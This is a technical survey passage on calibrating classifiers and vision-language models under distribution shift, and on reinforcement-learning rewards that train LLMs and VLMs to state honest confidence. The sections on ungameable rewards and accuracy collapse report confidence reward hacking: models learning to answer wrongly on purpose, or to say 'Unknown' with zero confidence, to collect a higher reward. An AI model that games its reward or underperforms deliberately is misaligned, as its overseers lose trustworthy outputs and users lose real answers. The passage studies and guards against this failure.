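Under much stronger assumptions, calibration in several domains can guarantee calibration in every domain. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) begins with the example of a classifier that gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on a feature whose meaning differs between hospitals, such as marks technicians put on X-rays.

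The reasoning is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features to get a score $s$. In hospital $i$, let $m_i$ be the difference between the mean scores of ill and healthy patients, and $v_i$ the variance of the score within each group. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, half of the patients are ill, and the two means lie equally far on either side of zero, then

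$$\ln\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid s)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid s)} = \frac{m_i}{v_i}\,s.$$

A classifier that always converts the same score into the same probability can be calibrated in every hospital only if $m_i/v_i$ is the same in all of them.

Suppose the score is the sum of two independent features with variance 1. One is a symptom, whose mean differs by 1 between ill and healthy patients in both hospitals. The other is the technician's mark, whose mean differs by 1 in hospital A but not at all in hospital B. The ratio is therefore 2/2 = 1 in hospital A and 1/2 in hospital B, so a score of 2.2 means a 90% chance of illness in A and 75% in B. If the classifier ignores the mark, the ratio is 1 in both.

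With only a few hospitals, a classifier could be calibrated in all of them while using several unstable features whose effects happen to cancel. Wald and colleagues prove that, barring exact coincidences between domains, a linear classifier calibrated in more than twice as many domains as there are unstable features must give every unstable feature a weight of zero. It is then calibrated in new domains too.

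The theorem requires normally distributed features and unlimited data. It also assumes that a hospital has no direct influence on the disease and that there are no hidden variables. In the version above, the share of ill patients must be the same at every hospital. The theorem also requires many domains, and a network with 100 unstable features would need more than 200 hospitals. Wald and colleagues treat the result as motivation for their methods, not as a full justification.

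Their main method sums a calibration error over the domains and adds it to the training loss as a penalty. The penalty is zero only for a classifier that is calibrated in every domain, which is why they call it a proper scoring rule. It is not proper in the sense used here because, as with ECE, a classifier that ignores the image can also reach zero. The ordinary classification loss is needed to rule out such classifiers.

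On tissue images from a hospital not used in training, the penalty raised accuracy in detecting tumours from 67% to 76%. Fitting a calibrator to the pooled validation images raised it to 71%, as did a version that minimizes the error of the worst domain. On satellite images, the penalty raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 33% to 44%. These accuracy gains are large, and they support the idea that the penalty discourages unstable features. But the main results don't include calibration error in the new domains, so they don't show whether the model's confidence was right in those domains.

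### Tracking density in a vision-language model

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present DDA-UQ in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. The method, which they apply to CLIP, combines density with updates from the test images. It models CLIP's image vectors as a mixture of normal distributions, one for each class, and computes two numbers for each image. The first is the negative log-density, which is high for an image unlike any of the classes. The second is the entropy of the class probabilities under the mixture, which is high for an image that lies between classes.

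A small network uses these two numbers to rescale the image's features and then outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. At test time, the network stays fixed, but the mixture's means and shared covariance are updated with a moving average over the unlabelled test images. One version updates them after each image, and the other computes them from the entire test set in advance.

The design addresses a problem with learned risk scores. ViLU, an earlier method that learns to predict CLIP's mistakes from labelled familiar images, gave high risk scores to cartoons of a lynx whether or not CLIP had recognised the animal. CLIP is more accurate on ImageNet-R (74%) than on ordinary ImageNet photographs (67%), so a score that rises on every drawing is badly wrong. The difference in accuracy may be partly because ImageNet-R has fewer classes. The table gives the AUROC for separating CLIP's mistakes from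 its correct answers. DOTA is a general method for adapting CLIP to test images.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own confidence | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.721 |
| ViLU | 0.895 | 0.782 | 0.734 |
| ViLU with DOTA | 0.918 | 0.841 | 0.805 |
| DDA-UQ, whole test set | 0.912 | 0.889 | 0.847 |
| DDA-UQ, image by image | 0.924 | 0.905 | 0.863 |

ViLU with DOTA is the fairest comparison, because both versions of DDA-UQ also use test images. DDA-UQ was about six points better than ViLU with DOTA on the two shifted sets. It also had higher AUROCs than the best competing method for separating ImageNet's classes from unknown ones: 0.951 versus 0.938 for textures, 0.967 versus 0.955 for house numbers, and 0.961 versus 0.942 for scenes. However, the competing method had fewer false positives on house numbers.

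Zhou and colleagues report only AUROC and the false positive rate, which measure ranking, although they often describe these results as better calibration. The training targets also make calibration unlikely. A mistake between similar classes gets a target below 1, and a correct answer with a close runner-up gets a target above 0. Suppose half the answers in some group are wrong, and the targets are 0.6 for the mistakes and 0.1 for the correct answers. Cross-entropy is then lowest at a risk score of 0.35, while the true risk is 0.50. A calibrator fitted on labelled images could correct this on familiar data, but the correction might not hold on shifted data.

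### What each method must see in advance

All of these methods need labelled familiar images. The table lists what else they need.

| Method | Extra data for fitting | Test images needed before it can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Reject or classify | None | None |
| Unified calibration | None | None |
| Adaptive calibrator ensemble | None | A batch, without labels |
| Nearest corrupted calibration set | Corrupted copies | A test set, without labels |
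| One temperature for all corrupted sets | Corrupted copies | None |
| Cascaded temperatures | Altered copies | A test set, without labels |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | Labels from several domains | None |
| Calibration penalty across domains | Labels from several domains, and further training | None |
| DDA-UQ | None | A whole test set, or a stream, without labels |

In tests of the adaptive ensemble, batches of 64 images worked almost as well as the full set. A hospital could collect that many scans from a new machine in its first days, but a car entering a tunnel needs the right confidence at once, so a method that works on single images suits it better.

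The adaptive ensemble also miscalibrates batches that contain unknown classes. Suppose half the images in a batch are familiar, with a mean confidence of 0.90, and half are of unknown classes, with a mean of 0.50. The mean for the whole batch is then 0.70. If the mean on the calibration set was 0.90, the ensemble computes an $\alpha$ of 0.70/0.90, or 0.78, and lowers confidence on every image. The familiar images, which were calibrated, become underconfident, and the unknown ones are still overconfident.

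DDA-UQ has a different risk, because its density model adapts to whatever images are common in use. That helps in lasting fog, since foggy images should come to count as familiar. But if a new species starts appearing often in front of a wildlife camera, the same updates could make it count as familiar too. Without labels, the system can't distinguish a known class whose appearance has changed from a class it has never learned.

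## Rewards for stating confidence honestly

A calibrator corrects the scores of a finished model. Language models and vision-language models (VLMs) can also state a confidence in their answer, such as "70%", and developers can train this stated confidence directly, often with reinforcement learning. The model writes several complete answers to each question, called rollouts, and a program gives each one a reward. Training makes the rollouts with higher rewards more likely. A confidence reward depends on both the stated confidence and whether the answer is right.

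Most experiments with confidence rewards have used text questions and language models with at most 8 or 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Why rewarding correct answers is not enough

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p$ whether the model states a confidence of 0.05 or 0.99. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, this reward does nothing to lower the model's confidence in wrong answers. The reward also favours guessing, since a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0.

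In practice, confidence tends to rise during this training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tracked its confidence on a set of competition problems. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as ECE over only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

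They are not quite right to argue that the best strategy under this reward is always to put all the probability on a single response, because a model could earn just as much by spreading it over several correct responses. But the reward does nothing to prevent the model from concentrating its probability on one.

### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Let $c$ be the stated confidence, and let $o$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

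$$R = o - (c-o)^2.$$

A right answer earns 0.99 with a confidence of 0.9 and 0.36 with a confidence of 0.2. A wrong answer earns −0.81 and −0.04 respectively. The expected reward is

$$p\bigl(1-(1-c)^2\bigr) - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right, and its value there is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also earns more on average by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while one with a 0.3 chance earns 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

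The formula depends only on the confidence and the correctness of the answer, so it applies unchanged to questions about images. *VL-Calibration* (2026) presents the same reward for VLMs.

### Results on trained and untrained questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 text-only questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other text-only question sets not used in training, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

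| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, untrained sets | ECE, untrained sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward made calibration worse on the untrained sets, while RLCR roughly halved the original model's calibration error there. But RLCR's ECE was still seven times as high on the untrained sets as on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are often high in absolute terms.

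A second experiment that used maths problems for training gave weaker results. RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on datasets not used in training, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for the correctness reward. Its Brier score on the datasets not used in training was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% confidence every time.

RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward accounts for most of the improvement. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the datasets it was not trained on. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness reduced its ECE only to 0.34 and 0.39, respectively.

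Researchers disagree about whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on HotpotQA, but Ma and colleagues found a larger drop on five maths benchmarks. They prove that for an overconfident model, the best training step for accuracy conflicts with the best one for calibration. The proof assumes that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so making right answers more likely also raises average confidence, which is already too high. This conflict between training steps is compatible with the result that accuracy and honesty are both best at RLCR's optimum.

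DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the answer, and a calibration reward only to the words that state the confidence. On maths benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of training for correctness alone and cut the original model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.128.

### Holding the answers fixed

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two goals completely. The model first answers the question, then training holds that answer fixed and changes only how the model states its confidence. For a stated confidence $c$, the reward is $\ln c$ if the answer is right and $\ln(1-c)$ if it is wrong. This is the log-loss with its sign reversed, so it is a proper scoring rule.

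Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA, a set of text trivia questions, lowered ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Transfer to other question sets was mixed. ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, on common-sense questions.

They also trained a separate classifier on the model's internal activity. It did slightly better on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.019, but worse on the medical questions (0.210) and much worse on the common-sense questions (0.482). *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) uses a similar separate network for a medical VLM and trains it only after reinforcement learning ends.

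This log reward requires fixed answers, because a model that could change its answers would get the maximum reward of 0 by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of 0.

### Conditions for a reward that cannot be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this strategy confidence reward hacking. They consider any reward that pays $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, and set three conditions for ruling out hacking:

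- $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls.
- For every $p$, the expected reward $p f(c) + (1-p)g(c)$ is highest at $c=p$.
- If the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward rises with $p$, so a better answer always earns more.

Their theorem turns these conditions into a simple test. A reward with smooth $f$ and $g$ meets all three, allowing for flat stretches and ties, exactly when some function $w(c) \ge 0$ satisfies

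$$f'(c) = (1-c)\,w(c), \qquad g'(c) = -c\,w(c),$$

and $f \ge g$ as the confidence approaches 0. If $w$ is positive everywhere, the conditions hold strictly. (Tan and colleagues use $h=-w$.)

The derivative of the expected reward shows why the test works. With respect to $c$, it is

$$p(1-c)\,w(c) - (1-p)\,c\,w(c) = (p-c)\,w(c),$$

which is positive below $p$ and negative above it, so honesty is best. For an honest model, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to $p$ is $f(p)-g(p)$. This difference never shrinks as $p$ grows, because its own derivative is $w(p)$. It is therefore enough to check that a right answer with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one.

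RLCR has $w=2$ and only just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0. Doubling its Brier penalty would make it fail, since a right answer with a confidence of 0 would then earn −1. An honest attempt would have an expected reward of $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is $0.3 - 0.42 = -0.12$ at $p=0.3$, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would still earn 0.

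The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under RLCR, under RLCR with the doubled penalty, and under the sum of the correctness reward and the log reward.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty | Correctness plus log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

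With the doubled penalty, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.5. With the log reward, the chance has to be above about 0.65. All of these rewards make it best to state confidence honestly for any given answer, so a proper scoring rule alone doesn't prevent hacking.

### Accuracy collapse in training

Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with these rewards on several sets of text questions. The table gives accuracy on easy and hard questions. The HotpotQA questions are again missing some paragraphs, and DeepMath and BigMath are collections of maths problems.

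| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.210 | 0.531 | 0.419 | 0.954 | 0.323 |
| RLCR | 0.632 | 0.203 | 0.511 | 0.398 | 0.953 | 0.312 |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 0.530 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.319 |
| Correctness plus log reward | 0.202 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.939 | 0.275 |
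| Brier penalty only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On HotpotQA, the doubled penalty cut accuracy by about 15% on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. Some of its answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero even on the easy questions, although a model trained for correctness gets more than half of them right. Perhaps the model was less accurate early in training, when giving up earned a higher reward, and after that it had no successful attempts to learn from. But on BigMath, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, even on hard questions with a success rate of about 0.3. The theorem shows which rewards favor hacking, but not whether a model will learn to hack in a particular training run.

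Passing the test doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. Accuracy with the Brier-log hybrid, one of the safe rewards, was only 0.331 on the easy DeepMath questions.

A log reward is safe if its weight is small enough and the stated confidence is kept from getting too extreme. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19, which is safe for confidences above 1/203, and found no sign of hacking.

### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

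The function $w$ can vary with confidence, so many rewards are safe. Tan and colleagues order some of them from an overconfident end, with light penalties for overconfidence, to an underconfident end, with heavy ones. The Overconfidence-$k$ family is near the overconfident end and penalizes overconfidence more lightly as $k$ grows. RLCR is in the middle, and the Brier-log hybrid is at the underconfident end. The hybrid gives a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, which makes $w = 1/(1-c)$, so errors matter most at high confidence.

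Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. The table gives the expected reward a model loses by stating a confidence of 0.8 or 0.4 instead of 0.6.

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.8 | Loss from stating 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

In the experiments, models trained with rewards nearer the overconfident end tended to be more overconfident. On BigMath, Overconfidence-1000 left the model almost as overconfident as the correctness reward did, while RLCR and the hybrid produced good calibration. Two other small models showed a similar trend, except in one run where many answers had the wrong format.

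Every strictly proper reward, symmetric or not, is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. Making the penalty asymmetric changes only how the model errs when it can't reach that optimum, for example because it is too small or has not trained for long enough. An asymmetric reward that favours underconfidence may therefore lower the model's confidence on unfamiliar images, but it may also lower it on familiar ones.

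The reward also has no direct effect on kinds of input that never appear in training. Suppose a VLM trains on photographs of cows and camels, and a user then shows it a screwdriver and asks which of the two animals it is. Training never scored a rollout about a screwdriver, so the stated confidence depends on how the model generalizes from the animals. Adding screwdrivers to the training set would let the reward directly affect confidence on them, but the best confidence for look-alikes would then depend on the share of unknown images in that set, as it does in outlier training.

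Some caution carries over to new questions, as Damani and colleagues' results show, but often not enough. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on maths problems and tested it on two maths test sets. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

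### How GRPO's normalization causes overconfidence

Even a proper reward can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with others for the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the rollout.

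Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used the log reward to study models that predict the probability of a partly random yes-or-no event. All the rollouts in a group have the same outcome and differ only in the probability they state. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time, and three rollouts state 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72. The table covers the rollout that states 0.72.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
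|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | +0.028 | −0.068 | about 0 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1.22 | −1.24 | +0.48 |

Before the division, a small gain in most cases balances a larger loss in the rest, so training barely moves the stated probability away from 0.70. The rewards vary more within the group when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the loss more than the gain. Once the two are about the same size, the more frequent outcome determines the direction of training, and the stated probability keeps rising. For events that happen less than half the time, training pushes the probability down.

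In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, a model trained with GRPO learned to state either the lowest or the highest probability available, with an ECE of 0.239. When GRPO's division by the standard deviation was removed, ECE was 0.002. Bereket and Leskovec then used data from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict from a text description whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was almost the same. Models trained with two other algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation were also well calibrated. Calculations with a Brier reward showed a similar bias in the advantages.

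The bias should be weaker in ordinary question answering, where a group often contains both right and wrong answers and most of the standard deviation comes from the difference between their rewards. It should be strongest when every rollout gives the same answer, which may be common when a VLM only has to name what is in a picture. Tan and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation in their experiments.

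### A test with images

EmoCaliber (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a VLM that names the emotion a picture evokes and states its confidence. The researchers built it from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL in three stages. They first trained it on written examples of reasoning about emotions. They then taught it to state a confidence, with target values above 0.5 for right answers and below 0.5 for wrong ones. Among wrong answers, those closer to the correct emotion got higher targets, such as contentment instead of amusement. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO.

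The experiments compare four versions of the last stage, using each of two rewards with and without division by the standard deviation. The shifted images include abstract paintings and artistic photographs, but the correct emotion is always on the list. The table gives Brier scores for tasks with six or more emotions.

| Last stage | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0.229 |
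| RLCR, with division | 0.451 | 0.403 |
| RLCR, without division | 0.428 | 0.416 |
| Correctness plus log reward, with division | 0.446 | 0.398 |
| Correctness plus log reward, without division | 0.228 | 0.224 |

Three of the four versions nearly doubled the Brier score. Accuracy on familiar images was about 54%, so a model that always reported full confidence would score about 0.46, close to these versions' scores. Removing the division was not enough with RLCR. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Brier penalty constrains confidence too weakly. The log reward does penalize near-certain mistakes much more.

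The successful version fails Tan and colleagues' test because giving up would earn a higher reward than an honest attempt with a 54% chance of success. Yet accuracy on familiar images rose by about one percentage point. The training also penalized large departures from the starting model, which may have kept the model from learning to give up.

Reinforcement learning improved calibration only slightly, even when it worked. ECE fell from 0.147 to 0.136 on familiar images and from 0.130 to 0.122 on shifted ones. The supervised stages probably account for most of the calibration, since ECE was already nearly this low before reinforcement learning began. The tests didn't include pictures for which none of the listed emotions was correct.

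### Supervised and reinforcement training under shift

In January 2026, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared supervised training with GRPO using a correctness reward. Their models choose from a short list of options in response to text. The confidence is the probability that the model gives to its final choice, not a number it writes out. They trained on 500 common-sense questions or 500 content-moderation examples, and tested on the same dataset and on a different one for the same task. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy before ECE:

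| Training | Common sense, trained | Common sense, untrained | Moderation, trained | Moderation, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5%, 0.168 | 91.6%, 0.072 | 81.8%, 0.173 | 83.6%, 0.155 |
| Supervised | 81.3%, 0.060 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 86.8%, 0.068 |
| GRPO | 83.8%, 0.148 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 86.2%, 0.135 |
| Combined | 82.4%, 0.106 | 95.6%, 0.018 | 88.5%, 0.071 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

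Supervised training gave better calibration than GRPO on all four datasets, including those not used in training, but GRPO was usually more accurate. The common-sense dataset not used in training was easier than the one used in training, so good results there don't show that confidence falls when questions get harder.

Yaldiz and colleagues traced GRPO's overconfidence to the reasoning before the final choice. The original models gave that choice a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of responses, so GRPO had almost no cautious responses to reinforce. When the researchers substituted reasoning for a different option, the models switched to that option in at least 92% of cases, still with a probability close to 1. The final probability therefore mostly measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, rather than how likely that option is to be right.

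The combined method trains the reasoning with GRPO and adds a supervised loss for the final choice. The target gives the chosen option a probability of 1 if it is right, and gives all $K$ options equal probability if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the confidence that minimizes this loss is $p + (1-p)/K$, which is too high by $(1-p)/K$. With two options and $p = 0.8$, the confidence would be 0.90. Uniform targets in outlier training produce an excess of the same form.

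Wang and colleagues found a similar shortage of cautious responses in three language models, where fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5 before reinforcement learning. They prove that the expected push towards a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. For example, a model might state only 0.3 or 0.9 when the right confidence is 0.3. RLCR would then push it towards 0.3 about 25 times as strongly if it stated 0.3 half the time as if it did so 1% of the time.

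The remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With a success rate of 0.6, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across all 50 answers is still 0.6. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for each target value, so the model learns to use the whole scale.

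They tested Qwen3-8B on eight sets of maths problems, the subject of its training, and on eight sets of other text questions.

| Training | ECE, maths | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness reward | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

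On the other questions, supervised training alone had a lower ECE than RLCR but was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was even below the original model's, so lowering confidence on all answers probably accounts for much of the improvement in ECE. Using both methods gave the best results on all three measures, but ECE was still about twice as high on the other questions as on maths.

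## Rewards that tie confidence to what the image shows

RLCR, the Brier reward from the last section, doesn't measure whether the model used the picture. A vision-language model could score fairly well by learning that it usually gets counting questions right and geometry questions wrong. Its confidence would then stay the same even when a picture was too blurred to read.

There is evidence that models behave somewhat like this. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) gradually added noise to the part of an image that held the evidence for the answer, and the models stayed confident as the evidence disappeared. That paper and work by several other groups have therefore added image-dependent terms to training.

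### Comparing a clean image with a corrupted copy

In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) pair each training image with a corrupted copy. The model answers the same question eight times for each version and states a confidence between 0 and 1 each time. The training signal combines the usual reward for correct answers with two penalties.

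The corruption loss matches each rollout for the clean image with one for the corrupted image, in the order the model produced them:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; c_{\text{corrupted}} - c_{\text{clean}} + m + \alpha s\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the severity of the corruption, from 0 to 1, $m$ is a fixed margin, and $\alpha$ sets how much the required gap grows with severity. The loss is zero only if confidence on the clean image exceeds confidence on the corrupted image by at least $m + \alpha s$. For example, with $m = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.10$ and $s = 0.4$, the required gap is 0.09. A model that gives 0.90 for both images has a loss of 0.09, while one that gives 0.90 for the clean image and 0.80 for the corrupted image has a loss of zero.

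The ranking loss compares rollouts for the same version of the image. For every pair of a right and a wrong answer, it is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.05 - (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{wrong}})\bigr),$$

so the right answer needs a confidence at least 0.05 higher.

Cui and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions from three collections, mostly about science and geometry. They corrupted copies of the images in eight ways, including noise, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Half of the corrupted copies had a severity of 0.2, 40% had 0.4, and 10% had 0.6. They tested on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using both clean images and images with the same eight corruptions at severities from 0.2 to 1.0.

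### Why a margin is not a proper score

Both losses depend only on differences between confidences. Lowering every confidence by 0.30 changes neither loss, so they can't determine how high the model's confidence should be.

The corruption loss can penalize even a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models in the experiments, had an accuracy of 0.630 on clean images and 0.618 on severely corrupted ones, so its confidence should fall by about 0.01 on average. The table rounds these accuracies to 0.63 and 0.62 and assumes a required gap of 0.05, because the paper doesn't give $m$ or $\alpha$.

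| Confidence, clean | Confidence, corrupted | Corruption loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Only the honest model is penalized. The same problem would arise during training, where 90% of the corrupted copies had a severity of 0.2 or 0.4. At those severities, the model's average accuracy was 0.631, slightly higher than on clean images, so calibrated confidence should hardly have fallen. Accuracy may not have dropped because the corruptions left enough of the image readable, or because the model could answer many of the questions from the text alone.

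The model was so overconfident that almost any reduction in confidence would have helped. The required gap would do more harm to a well-calibrated model.

The ranking loss does use correctness, but it isn't proper either. Suppose a question has two possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and the model's preferred answer is right with probability $p$. If its confidence in that answer is higher by $d$, the expected loss is

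$$p\,\max(0,\,0.05-d) + (1-p)\,\max(0,\,0.05+d).$$

The expected loss is lowest at $d = 0.05$ for any $p$ between 0.5 and 1. With $p = 0.9$, honest confidences of 0.90 and 0.10 have an expected loss of 0.085, while confidences of 0.90 and 0.85 have an expected loss of only 0.01. Minimising the ranking loss therefore produces the right order but pushes the gap towards 0.05, however large the true difference is.

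It also has no effect when every rollout for a question is wrong, because there is no right answer to compare with. This always happens when an unknown-class image has no correct option on the list.

Cui and colleagues argue for relative targets partly because a label of right or wrong is not a well-calibrated probability, especially for a borderline answer. Comparing answers to the same question also keeps the difficulty roughly constant and requires only that better reasoning earn more confidence. They expect relative targets to improve accuracy too, since the model has to distinguish good reasoning from bad.

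The argument about labels is weak, because a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability, even though each label is only right or wrong. The point about difficulty is better, but it supports adding comparisons to a proper score rather than replacing it.

A simpler alternative would be to apply a Brier reward to the rollouts for both versions of each image. The reward would then favour lowering confidence by as much as corruption lowered accuracy, whether that was 0.01 or 0.30. Nobody would have to choose $m$ or $\alpha$. The experiments don't include RLCR, so they can't show whether relative targets work better.

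### Results on corrupted images

The table below gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The average covers clean, mildly corrupted and severely corrupted images. The last two columns give the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the mean confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin and is an upper limit on it otherwise.

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severe | Average ECE | Accuracy + ECE, clean | Accuracy + ECE, severe |
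|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 0.630 | 0.618 | 0.330 | 0.953 | 0.958 |
| With corruption loss | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.305 | 0.922 | 0.926 |
| With ranking loss | 0.660 | 0.648 | 0.340 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| With both | 0.643 | 0.624 | 0.284 | 0.913 | 0.918 |

Using both losses cut the average ECE from 0.330 to 0.284. The last two columns suggest that training made the model a little less confident on all images but didn't make its confidence fall as the image got worse, which was the aim. If the model was overconfident throughout, as seems likely, its mean confidence was about 0.91 on clean images and 0.92 on severely corrupted ones.

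The model was still very overconfident. Its average Brier score improved from 0.342 to 0.300, but it would have scored 0.25 by giving every answer a confidence of 0.50.

Training with both losses also improved the two other models. For InternVL-3.5-8B, average ECE fell from 0.359 to 0.311 and accuracy rose from 0.438 to 0.544. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, average ECE fell from 0.329 to 0.294 and accuracy rose from 0.514 to 0.580. Both accuracy gains were much larger than the 7B model's.

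Cui and colleagues also trained five versions of the 7B model, each with a single severity of corruption. The versions trained at 0.2 and 0.4 had lower ECE at every test severity than those trained at 0.6 or above, even on severely corrupted test images. Cui and colleagues suggest that heavy corruption makes the training signal unstable and can cause systematic underconfidence. The loss formula is consistent with this, because the gap it requires grows with severity while accuracy barely changes. Raising the weight of the corruption loss from 0.3 to 0.4 cut accuracy from 0.634 to 0.589 and increased ECE.

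### Separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

A model can get a question about an image wrong because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly about what it saw. *VL-Calibration* therefore trains a model to describe the image, reason from the description, and state a separate confidence in each, from 0 to 10. After rescaling to between 0 and 1, the harmonic mean of the two is the confidence in the answer:

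$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

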